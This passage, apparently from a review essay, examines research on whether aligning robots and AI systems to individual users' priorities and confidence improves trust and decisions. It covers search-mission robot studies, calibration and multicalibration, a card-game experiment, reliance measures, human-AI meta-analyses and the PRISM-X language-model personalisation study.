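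Following advice is weaker evidence than rejecting it. If the person had gone in unprotected as advised, the belief in 0.8 would have fallen only to 0.41. With trust at 0.9, it would have fallen only to 0.49, because someone so trusting would probably have followed the advice whatever their priorities. A rejection is equally informative at any level of trust below 1, because the factor (1 − *t*) cancels out, but people who trust the robot more are less likely to reject its advice, so it learns more slowly from them.

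The robot also has to estimate trust. Bhat and Shi's model represents trust as a beta distribution, a curve with two parameters, *α* and *β*, and an average of *α* / (*α* + *β*). The model increases *α* when the robot's advice succeeds and *β* when it fails, by amounts that vary between people. If *α* and *β* both start at 2, trust averages 0.5. A success that adds 1 to *α* raises the average to 0.6, and a failure that then adds 2 to *β* lowers it to 0.43. The model counts advice as successful if it did at least as well as the alternative would have, judged by the person's own weights and what was really in the building.

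### Two experiments with different starting points

Bhat and Shi ran the comparison twice. In Experiment 1, with 30 people, the robots started with an informed estimate of *w*, taken from earlier players of the same game, who leaned towards protecting health. In Experiment 2, with 24 people, the robots started with every weight equally likely.

| Average score | Exp. 1: fixed | Exp. 1: learning-only | Exp. 1: adaptive | Exp. 2: fixed | Exp. 2: learning-only | Exp. 2: adaptive |
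|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust slider, whole mission (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust questionnaire (0–100) | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
| Intention to rely (1–7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Advice followed (of 40 sites) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload (0–100) | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Performance (0–100) | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

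In Experiment 2, people trusted the adaptive robot much more than the other robots, followed its advice more often and found the work less demanding. The learning-only robot, which learned a person's priorities but did not act on them, did hardly better than the fixed one, including on trust.

Adapting brought no gain in Experiment 1. The only significant difference was that people were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the fixed one. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive robot's small adjustments made it seem less predictable. The difference may also be due to chance, because they tested seven measures. If the robots were equivalent and the measures independent, there would be a 30% chance of at least one significant difference.

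### How much came from matching the average person

The adaptive robot's success in Experiment 2 depends on what it was compared with. Bhat and Shi do not give the weights that the fixed and learning-only robots kept. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller study with the same uninformed start, and explains that the uniform starting estimate also set the weights for those two kinds of robot. A uniform distribution from 0 to 1 has an average of 0.5. In Experiment 1, the corresponding weights were apparently close to the health-leaning average, since Bhat and Shi attribute the lack of a gain to the robots already being well aligned at the start.

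A robot with a health weight (*w*) of 0.5 gives health and time equal weight, whereas most participants cared more about health. In the simulated version of the game, where an injury and a delay carry equal penalties, the robot should recommend sending in the armoured robot once the chance of a gunman exceeds (1 − *w*) / *w*. That threshold is 100% at *w* = 0.5, so the robot would tell people to go in unprotected even when a gunman was almost certainly there. The laboratory robots may have given more varied advice, because participants followed it at 28 of 40 sites even though 23 sites held gunmen. Still, their advice was probably too risky for most people.

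Once a robot favours health, learning exactly how much a person favours it may change the robot's advice little. The threshold keeps falling as the weight on health rises, but in the simulation the drone's readings cluster around 10% for empty buildings and 90% for occupied ones. If a robot considered only the current site, varying the weight between about 0.53 and 0.91 would not change its advice at either reading. If the laboratory readings were similar, the adaptive robot mainly had to learn that its user favoured health, which was true of nearly everyone.

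The results fit this explanation. Trust was 0.73 for the fixed robot with the average person's weights in Experiment 1, and 0.65 for the robot that learned each person's weights from scratch in Experiment 2. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Measuring how much personal learning adds would require the same people to use both robots.

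Bhat and Shi conclude that adapting helps only when designers lack a good initial estimate. They add that an average would fit less well in a more diverse population, or in a task where people's priorities were more evenly divided. Both points are reasonable, but neither experiment tested them.

### What happened to performance

Bhat and Shi scored each mission by the participant's own priorities:

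performance = *ŵ* × (% of health remaining) + (1 − *ŵ*) × (% of time remaining)

The weight *ŵ* is the one the participant stated just before the mission. Someone who finishes with 60% of their health and 30% of their time scores 54 if they put a weight of 0.8 on health, and 39 if they put 0.3 on it. This is a sensible outcome measure for a study of alignment, since it does not reward people for pursuing the researchers' goals. But participants restated their priorities before every mission, so a score could change even if someone played the same way.

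In Experiment 2, performance was 45.9 with the fixed robot, 49.1 with the learning-only robot and 51.6 with the adaptive one, but these differences were not statistically significant. Trust was about 1.15 standard deviations higher with the adaptive robot than with the fixed one, and performance was about 0.33 standard deviations higher. Bhat and Shi describe performance as unchanged, but the data don't establish that, because 24 people may have been too few to detect a gain of that size. In Experiment 1, performance was lower with the adaptive robot (55.8) than with the fixed one (61.5), and that difference was not significant either.

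Comparing the two experiments weakly suggests that poorly chosen weights lowered performance. The fixed robot's teams scored 15.6 points lower in Experiment 2 than in Experiment 1, while the adaptive robot's teams scored only 4.2 points lower. If the people in Experiment 2 had simply been worse at the game, we would expect similar gaps with both robots. Bhat and Shi did not test this pattern, and it also depends on comparing groups that were not randomly assigned.

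*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, the follow-up chapter by Bhat and colleagues, offers an explanation for the flat performance. Participants could see the drone's reading and the average search times, which was usually enough to make a good decision without advice, so their choices were much the same with every robot. The adaptive robot learned to recommend what they would have done anyway, which pleased them but gave them little new information. A robot with important information that its user lacked might have produced a different result.

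Participants believed they performed better with the adaptive robot, and they felt less frustrated. Less effort and frustration could be worthwhile in themselves, especially over a long shift, but they are not evidence that the mission went better. *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), a University of Michigan press release about the study, opens by saying that both trust and team performance improved, but later quotes Bhat as saying that *perceived* performance rose. The smaller 2023 study's conclusion also mentions an improvement in performance, but its results cover only trust and agreement with the robot.

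### Four measures of trust

Bhat and Shi measured trust with the slider, a nine-question survey, questions about intention to rely on the robot, and a count of how often people followed its advice. In Experiment 2 all four rose together. In Experiment 1 people followed the fixed and adaptive robots equally often, at 36 of 40 sites, but said they were less willing to rely on the adaptive one. Adapting therefore appeared either to make no difference or to do harm, depending on which of these two measures was used.

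The count does not isolate reliance, although it looks like the most objective of the four. Under the robot's own model of behaviour, a person with no trust still follows advice with probability *q*, because they would have chosen the same action anyway. If *q* were 0.70 with the fixed robot and 0.89 with the adaptive one, such a person would agree with them at 28 and 36 sites respectively, as participants did in Experiment 2. People may have relied more on the adaptive robot, or its advice may have been closer to what they would have chosen anyway. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by recording each person's choice before showing the advice.

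Slider ratings of trust depend heavily on recent events. Bhat and Shi's slider screen reminded participants whether a gunman had been in the building and what the robot had advised, so each rating was partly a reaction to the latest result. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an experiment with construction-style tasks, trust rose quickly after a robot succeeded and dropped sharply after it failed. An apology from the robot then restored some of the lost trust, although apologizing doesn't make a robot's next recommendation more accurate.

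Repeated ratings show whether trust is rising or falling, unlike a single rating, which *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) criticises as a "snapshot". In Experiment 2, where the fixed robot was badly matched, people lost confidence in it over the mission, and their trust averaged 0.42 but ended at 0.33. In Experiment 1, where the fixed robot was well matched, trust grew, averaging 0.73 and ending at 0.81.

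A trust scale is valid if it measures trust and not something else, such as liking or relief. One test is whether its scores predict what trust should affect. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) studied 29 people working with a robot that responded to their behaviour. Neither of the two trust scales it used was significantly related to how accurately people did the task, and for one measure of accuracy the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.20. People who performed better gave the robot lower scores for reliability. Trust seemed to depend more on how the conversation went.

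Those findings are imprecise. With 29 people, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the true correlation could be moderate. The researchers also tested many associations without correcting for the number of tests, so the surprising result about reliability could be a coincidence. If trust correlates only weakly with accuracy, researchers cannot use a trust score in place of a measure of performance. A trust scale could still be useful, since someone can trust a robot for good reasons and still do badly at a hard task.

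Opinions and behaviour can also differ when a robot merely talks about values. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), 17 people labelled pictures with two robot heads present. One robot related the pictures to human experience, for example by saying that it is wonderful to have someone to take care of you. The other commented on things like the colours. Fourteen participants correctly identified which robot was meant to be aware of values. They also rated it more loyal (4.29 against 3.82 on a six-point scale) and looked at it more while it was speaking.

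Participants did not follow the value-aware robot significantly more than the other robot. They changed their answer in 2.8% of trials when only the value-aware robot disagreed with them, and in 1.0% when only the other robot did. These were three changed answers and one, so the experiment could hardly have detected a difference in influence. When both robots disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 23% of the time. The value-aware robot also did not share any particular participant's values, so the experiment tested the effect of seeming thoughtful about values more than the effect of alignment.

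### Simulated people

Bhat and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated people, which let them vary both priorities and danger widely. Mismatched priorities reduced trust mainly when gunmen were common. Simulated people who cared more about time than health trusted an adaptive robot and a robot with a fixed weight of 0.5 equally, because both gave the risky advice these people preferred. Those who cared more about health kept their trust only in the adaptive robot.

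The researchers programmed the simulated people to gain trust when advice served their priorities. The simulation therefore shows when alignment would matter if people behaved that way, but it cannot show that alignment builds trust in real people.

The rule also means that a person can come to distrust a robot that shares their priorities perfectly. Suppose a person and a robot both give health a weight of 0.95. They will both want to send the armoured robot whenever the chance of a gunman exceeds about 5%, which will be almost everywhere. If only 30% of buildings contain a gunman, the precaution will prove unnecessary in the other 70%. A person who judges the advice by results will count each of those cases as a failure, and if successes and failures carry equal weight, trust will drift towards 0.3. Bhat and colleagues conclude that complete alignment with very cautious people might reduce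 both trust and performance, and suggest looking for a compromise.

The human study that the chapter presents as confirmation of the simulation is Experiment 2 again, with the same 24 people and the same averages. The 12 students in the 2023 study may also be among those 24, since the researchers said then that they were still collecting data. The three publications that report a gain in trust may therefore all be based on one group of 24 people.

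### Robots and people that learn from each other

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studied whether people can also learn what a robot has understood about their priorities. Participants commanded three robot scouts looking for a safe route across a map of 400 tiles. The four goals were saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. The researchers told each participant how much weight to give each goal but hid these weights from the scouts. The scouts proposed moves and inferred the weights from which ones the participant accepted or rejected.

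The researchers randomly divided 135 people into three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals, one also saw a brief reason for each, and one saw a fuller account of the costs and benefits as well. The rank correlation between the scouts' estimates and the true weights was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. This means the scouts put about 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs of goals in the right order, ignoring ties. Explanations apparently helped people give more useful feedback. Full explanations also gave participants the most accurate picture of what the scouts had inferred.

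Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, even though their scouts ended up aligned to different degrees. This is weak evidence against the idea that better alignment automatically produces more trust. But the scouts always reached their destination eventually, so people in every group had little reason to distrust them.

The study provides less evidence about whether alignment benefits anyone. Participants pursued weights that the researchers had assigned, so the study did not examine what it is like to work with a robot that shares one's own priorities. Yuan and colleagues defined performance in the game as weighted progress on the four goals, and participants could see their scores as they played. They state that better alignment can improve performance, but they left testing this for future work.

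### When performance did improve

Much recent work on robot alignment has been tested without human participants. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2026 conference paper by Li, Shi and colleagues, tested its method on simulated people who chose ingredients or moved around a grid. *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* reports better teamwork from a robot that adapts to its partner's attitude to risk, also in simulation. A 2025 follow-up to the search experiments, listed in Bhat's *Publications*, studied online participants to learn how their priorities change with the situation, but compared the robots in simulation.

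Some experiments with people have found gains in performance. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), 20 people watched a robot arm move bottles, a can and a glass, and could intervene if they were worried. One version of the robot moved the glass, the most valuable object, first, while the other started with the bottles and left the glass until it had earned some trust. People intervened less with the robot that built up trust, and the team scored higher. Both robots had the same goals, so this was not a test of alignment, but it does show that trust can improve an outcome by stopping people from interrupting a robot that would have succeeded. In the search game, people made every decision themselves, so there were no such interruptions to avoid. The paper also warns that maximising trust alone does not always give the best performance.

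A robot can also help by predicting a person better, whether or not it adopts their priorities. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), participants built towers with a robot and knew from practice how likely each type of tower was to collapse. When the robot's model of the person accounted for their attitude to risk, the pair finished sooner and the robot took shorter paths, because it got in the way less often. Predicting where someone will reach next is useful in itself in a shared workspace, whereas in the search game the learning-only robot's knowledge of people's priorities made little difference to them.

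An experiment in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) gives the clearest evidence that a mismatch can harm performance. It paired risk-seeking and risk-averse people with robots that assumed either the correct attitude to risk or the opposite one. Teams with a mistaken robot earned less reward and completed fewer tasks, both in simulation and with human participants. The mistaken robots also led risk-averse people's teams to take more risks and risk-seeking people's teams to take fewer. The researchers argue that such a robot would also lose people's trust, but they infer this from the performance results, so the experiment does not show that trust and performance rise or fall together. Because the mistaken robots assumed the opposite of their partners' attitudes, the experiment shows the harm done by a serious misunderstanding,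 but not how much better a personalised robot would do than one built for the average person.

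## Did decisions improve? Matching an AI's confidence to a person's

In the search missions, a good result depended partly on what each participant cared about. Other decisions have a right answer, such as whether a patient has a disease, so researchers can count how often an AI helps people reach it. Alignment research on these tasks has focused on confidence. An AI often attaches a probability to its prediction, and the user has to decide how much to rely on it.

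### Why accurate confidence can mislead

Engineers usually try to calibrate an AI's confidence so that, for example, 60% of the cases it gives a 60% chance turn out positive. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that even with a perfectly calibrated AI, a rational user may be unable to reach the best decisions.

A rational user, in their sense, never becomes less inclined to act when the person's confidence and the AI's both rise. If a doctor would treat a patient when she and the AI are each 70% confident that treatment will help, she would also treat when both are 80% confident.

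The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate an example from their proof. It divides patients into six groups of equal size and shows the share of each group that treatment would help.

| Doctor's own confidence | AI gives 50% | AI gives 60% | AI gives 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 30% | 90% | no patients |
| High | 90% | 30% | 90% |

This AI is calibrated. The patients to whom it gives 50% fall equally into three groups, and treatment would help 30%, 30% and 90% of them, which averages 50%. But among the patients to whom it gives 60%, treatment would help 90% of those about whom the doctor has medium confidence and only 30% of those about whom she has high confidence. The best policy is to treat the first group and not the second, so the doctor would have to become less willing to treat as her own confidence rose. With that policy she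 would make the right decision for 80% of all patients, whereas the best a rational doctor can do is 73%.

Reversals like this can occur because the doctor has information the AI doesn't have. The AI's number is then right on average across her levels of confidence, but not at each level.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measure the problem with the maximum alignment error. Take any two situations where neither the person's confidence nor the AI's is lower in the second than in the first. The chance of a positive outcome should not be lower in the second either. The maximum alignment error is the largest drop that does occur:

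MAE = max [P(*Y* = 1 | *h*, *a*) − P(*Y* = 1 | *h′*, *a′*)], over all *h* ≤ *h′* and *a* ≤ *a′*

Here *h* is the person's confidence, *a* is the AI's, and *Y* = 1 means a positive outcome. In the table the error is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A rational user can make the best decisions if the error is zero, and can come close if it is small. But when every right decision is worth 1 and every wrong one 0, the guarantee still allows a loss of up to 2.5 times the error, which is 50 percentage points for an error of 0.2.

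An AI can be perfectly aligned in this sense and still often contradict its user, as long as higher confidence from either of them never goes with a lower chance of the outcome. We can therefore infer little about an AI that agrees with its user from findings about confidence alignment.

A designer can reduce the error by calibrating the AI separately at each level of the person's confidence, a method called multicalibration. For patients the doctor is highly confident about, the AI would then give 90%, 30% and 90% instead of 50%, 60% and 90%. With similar corrections at the other levels, a rational doctor could reach 80%. So could a doctor who simply followed the AI, because its new numbers already reflect her confidence.

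To test the theory on real decisions, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed existing records of 471 people who had judged paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and strangers' incomes with an AI's help. People with the AI outperformed the AI alone only on the cities, where the alignment error was lowest. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that alignment was the reason. The researchers advised caution and called for an experiment on a single task.

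### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ran that experiment with 703 people recruited online (*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, 2025). Of these, 302 only supplied data for adjusting the AI. The researchers randomly assigned the other 401 to four groups of about 100.

In each of 24 rounds, the game drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card and stated how confident they were that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence that it was red and could revise both answers. A correct final guess earned a point and a wrong one lost a point. Each point was worth £0.12 at the end.

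| Group | Cards that participants saw | AI | Maximum alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | A fair sample | Original | 0.06 |
| Biased away | Biased away from the AI's confidence | Original | 0.10 |
| Biased towards | Biased towards the AI's confidence | Original | 0.20 |
| Realigned | Biased towards the original AI's confidence | Adjusted by multicalibration | 0.12 |

To see how the cards changed the alignment, take an example with simpler numbers than the game's. Suppose the AI gives a 50% chance of red for each of two piles, one 60% red and the other 40% red. A fair sample will usually contain more red cards if it comes from the redder pile. In the "biased towards" group, participants saw too few red cards from the redder pile and too many from the other. They could then be more confident of red when red was less likely, which is an alignment error. In the "biased away" group,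 the cards exaggerated the difference between the piles.

The researchers counted a final guess as best if it named the colour of most cards in the pile, regardless of which card the game drew. When participants' first guess was not the best one, the rate at which they switched to the best guess was at least 0.15 higher in the unbiased and "biased away" groups than in the "biased towards" group. When their first guess was already the best one, the two better-aligned groups did slightly worse, by 0.01 and 0.02.

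The realigned group did better than the "biased towards" group by about 0.02, whether the first guess was right or wrong. The evidence for a gain was strong when the first guess was right (odds of more than 100 to 1) but weak when it was wrong (2.59 to 1).

### What the comparisons can show

The gain of 0.15 came from groups that all used the same AI. The researchers changed what participants knew, which a designer usually cannot do. A hospital, for example, can adjust its diagnostic software but cannot give its doctors different evidence to suit the software. The result supports the claim that the same AI helps some people more than others, depending on how their information relates to the AI's, but it does not show how much people gain when someone aligns the AI to them.

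Changing the cards also changed which mistakes people made. In the "biased away" group, the bias could hide a red majority only when the AI's confidence in red was higher than the true share of red cards, so the AI pointed to the right colour whenever the bias misled someone. In the "biased towards" group, the bias could also hide a red majority when the AI's confidence was below 50%, in which case the AI made the same mistake as the participant. Part of the 0.15 may therefore have come from the AI contradicting more of people's wrong guesses, rather than from people judging better when to listen. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez do report that first guesses conflicted with the AI over a wider range of games in the better-aligned groups.

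The theory also explains little of the gap. It predicts that misalignment lowers the best result a rational user can achieve, but this best result hardly differed between the groups. Most of the gap must have come from how well people used the information they had.

Only the realigned group can be used to test the effect of changing the AI. Participants in this group and the "biased towards" group saw cards dealt in the same way, so comparing the two supports the claim that multicalibration caused a slight improvement in people's guesses in this game. The gain of 0.02 amounts to one more best guess in every 50 rounds.

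It is less clear that alignment caused even this gain. As in the example of the doctor, the adjusted AI took the person's own confidence into account, so its estimates may simply have been more accurate. Another group with an equally accurate but less aligned AI would help separate the two explanations. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from a finer adjustment based on more data, but they have not tested this.

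Exclusions add some doubt to such a small effect. The researchers dropped participants whose confidence was unusual in more than one of three test rounds. This removed 17 people from the "biased towards" group and 9 from the realigned group, so the remaining groups may have differed slightly. The instructions also misled participants by telling them that the AI saw the whole pile but might make errors. Its confidence held only about as much information as 13 cards, fewer than the 21 that participants saw themselves. People who knew this might have relied on the AI less.

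### Calculating appropriate reliance

The card game's scores include rounds where the AI agreed with the participant's first guess. The usual measures of appropriate reliance, including those in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, exclude such cases because agreement does not show whether the person relied on the AI.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out two ratios, which it takes from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

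relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice / all wrong first decisions that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept despite wrong advice / all right first decisions that met wrong advice

Suppose a person and an AI each sort the same 100 hotel reviews into genuine and fake. The person's first decisions are right 70 times and the AI's are right 80 times.

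| First decision | AI's advice | Reviews | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 70%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) adds a third measure, accuracy in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, which here is 19/30, or 63%.

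The person gets 79 answers right, more than the 70 they get without help but fewer than the AI's 80. By keeping their own judgment, they get 7 reviews right that the AI gets wrong, but they also get 8 wrong that it gets right.

The ratios can hide how much an AI's advice could help. A second AI might also be right 80 times but share more of the person's mistakes. Suppose the person and this AI are both right on 68 reviews, only the AI is right on 12, only the person is right on 2, and both are wrong on 18. With the same two ratios, the person would average 76.6 right answers. Someone who judged the advice perfectly could get 82 right with this AI and 90 with the first one. Researchers therefore need to report how often the person and the AI disagreed along with the ratios, especially when they study alignment.

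Researchers also differ over what counts as appropriate reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three frameworks. When a person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, this counts as "appropriate reliance" in one framework and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. In the framework that uses the two ratios, reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone, so the 79 right answers would not qualify. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a stricter comparison with the best result anyone could achieve by combining the person's information with the AI's.

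These measures could help explain the gain of 0.15 in the card game. If relative AI reliance was higher in the better-aligned groups, people there were more willing to accept good advice. If it was the same, the gain came from the AI contradicting more of their mistakes.

### Learning when to rely on an AI

People who use an AI for months can learn from its successes and failures, and alignment might make this easier. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) examines how quickly a learner could find the best policy.

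Suppose a person has four levels of confidence and the AI has ten. Without alignment, the person may have to learn the right decision for each of the 40 combinations. Perfect alignment reduces this to learning four cut-offs for the AI's confidence, one for each of the person's own levels. For example, a doctor whose own confidence is low might learn to treat only if the AI's confidence is above 80%.

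The paper measures learning by regret, the total value a learner loses by not knowing the best policy from the start. Over *T* decisions, with |*H*| levels of human confidence and |*B*| levels of AI confidence, regret in the hardest cases grows at least in proportion to √(|*H*| × |*B*| × *T*). Under perfect alignment, a suitable learner can keep regret to roughly √(|*H*| × *T* × log *T*), however many confidence levels the AI has.

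Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested learning algorithms on data from the card game and from the 471 people who had judged paintings, sarcasm, cities and incomes. They recruited no new participants. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs had less regret than one that learned each combination separately, in all four card groups and in three of the four other tasks. The exception was judging incomes, where higher AI confidence did not reliably mean a higher chance of a high income.

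The algorithms succeeded even in the card group with the largest alignment error. They needed only a weaker condition, that at each level of the person's confidence, the outcome is more likely when the AI is more confident. An AI that meets this condition could be easy to learn from without being well aligned overall. People may learn less systematically than an algorithm. The theory also assumes that they always find out the right answer, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

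### Comparing people and AI with the better of the two

The card game compared people who had a well-aligned AI with people who had a less aligned one, but it also matters how well they would have done by always following the AI. The original AI's confidence took each of twelve values, from 1/13 to 12/13, equally often. Because it was calibrated, someone who always followed it would have been right about 73% of the time. Participants' first guesses had an expected accuracy of 66% to 68%, so an AI could improve their decisions and still leave them less accurate than if they had copied it.

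This is common in experiments on AI assistance. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, a version of *d* corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

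The loss was concentrated where the AI was stronger than people (*g* = −0.54). Where people were stronger, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues give examples from one earlier study, in which the AI was always 73% accurate. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, still less than the AI alone. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. This may be because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

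The result also varied by type of task. The loss appeared when people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, there was a gain, but it was not statistically significant (*g* = 0.19).

Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference. This fits the theory that ordinary confidence values are hard to use, but it also fits people paying little attention to them. The review did not compare aligned with unaligned confidence.

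Later work has qualified the average loss but not overturned it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, note that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. People working with AI tended to do better than the stronger of the two alone when they received this feedback (*g* = 0.12) and worse when they did not (*g* = −0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

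The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its advice. The estimate was then 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them might explain the contrast. Participants in the card game saw each drawn card, so a lack of feedback cannot explain why realignment helped so little.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, extended the evidence to generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies did not test the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents'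 work. They also included only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the AI systems are probably older than those people now use.

People and AI can have complementary knowledge even when people fail to use it. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which combining human and AI diagnoses gave more accurate results than using either alone. Combining them helped because people and AI systems made different kinds of errors, which partly cancelled out.

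## Does fitting a language model to one person help that person?

The best answer to many of the questions people ask a chatbot depends on who is asking, so personal alignment ought to have a good chance of helping. Developers already adapt chatbots to individual users by letting the chatbot remember past conversations, giving it a profile of the user, or training it on the user's ratings. Researchers call all of these methods personalisation.

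The most direct comparison of these methods, *PRISM-X*, builds on an earlier dataset called PRISM. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models for PRISM, rated the answers and described how they wanted an AI to behave. In September 2025, 530 of them, born in 52 countries, came back to try four models:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, as its developers released it.
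- The prompted model was a Llama model that received a description of the participant along with each question.
- The pooled model was the generic model after further training on the ratings of everyone in PRISM.
- The personal model had further training on the same ratings, together with a record of who had given each one.

Each participant talked to all four models side by side, in four conversations on different themes, such as a controversial issue or their emotional wellbeing. They did not know which model was which, and the models' positions on the screen were random. After each conversation they ranked the models and rated each one from 0 to 100.

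### How the two models learn from ratings

Both trained models learn from pairs of answers to the same question, where a participant preferred one answer to the other. The pooled model uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(*β* × [log(*p*₁ / *o*₁) − log(*p*₂ / *o*₂)])

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the model in training gives the preferred answer, and *o*₁ is the probability that the original model does. The corresponding probabilities for the rejected answer are *p*₂ and *o*₂. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how much the model can differ from the original.

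At the start of training both ratios are 1, and the loss is 0.69. With *β* set to 1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.22. Over thousands of pairs, the model moves towards whatever the raters tended to like.

The personal model also has ten "soft tokens" for each participant. These are lists of numbers that the model reads before the question, as if they were extra words. Everyone's tokens are mixtures of the same shared components, in proportions that the training adjusts to each person's ratings. The loss is a mixture too:

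loss = *α* × (loss with the person's own tokens) + (1 − *α*) × (loss with a generic user's tokens)

The personal model therefore learns from everyone and uses the tokens to represent how one person differs from the rest. This suits PRISM, which has only about 46 ratings per participant, far too few to train a separate model for each.

### Almost equally popular

| Model | Favourite after the first answer | Final rating, compared with the generic model | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the generic model |
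|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.78 (4.47 to 7.10) | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 (3.00 to 5.65) | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 (−4.93 to −2.30) | −$0.22 |

People clearly preferred both trained models to the generic one, but they showed little preference between the two. The personal model's ratings were 1.46 points higher than the pooled model's (95% interval about 0.1 to 2.8). In the rankings, the personal model had a 51% chance of beating the pooled one (interval 49% to 53%), where 50% would mean no difference. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 25 points, so training on pooled ratings had an effect (*d*) of about 0.17, and fitting the model to the individual added about 0.06.

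Even this small advantage depends on how the researchers handled technical faults. In 6.7% of conversations a model failed to answer at some point, and this happened most often with the pooled model. Participants rated a model about 56 points lower if its first answer failed. The main estimate, 1.46, adjusts for these faults. The gap was 0.90 when the researchers left out the affected conversations, and 0.41 when they left out every participant who had met a fault. If these two estimates are about as imprecise as the main one, neither is clearly different from zero. Both trained models beat the generic one in every version of the analysis.

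The trained models succeeded partly because their answers were longer. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one, and people tended to prefer longer answers. Before adjusting for length, the pooled model's odds of being someone's top-ranked model were 1.60 times the generic model's, and the personal model's odds were 1.70 times the generic model's. After the adjustment, the ratio was 1.19 for both.

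This adjustment may remove too much, since people may want fuller answers and may talk longer to a model they like. The researchers suggest the personal model's remaining advantage over the generic one reflects a fit to the individual, but the pooled model kept much the same advantage with no information about who each person was.

Participants also barely noticed the personal fit. On a 0 to 100 scale of how personalised each model seemed, the personal model scored only 1.45 points higher than the pooled one. When participants chose which first answer felt most personalised, they chose the one they liked best 79% of the time, so "personalised" may have meant little more than "good" to them.

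*PRISM-X* shows that this way of training on about 46 ratings produced little that participants could recognise as a match, so it cannot show that people are indifferent to a closely matched AI. A useful further test would give some participants the personal model with somebody else's tokens. If they liked it just as much, the individual part of the training would not be benefiting them.

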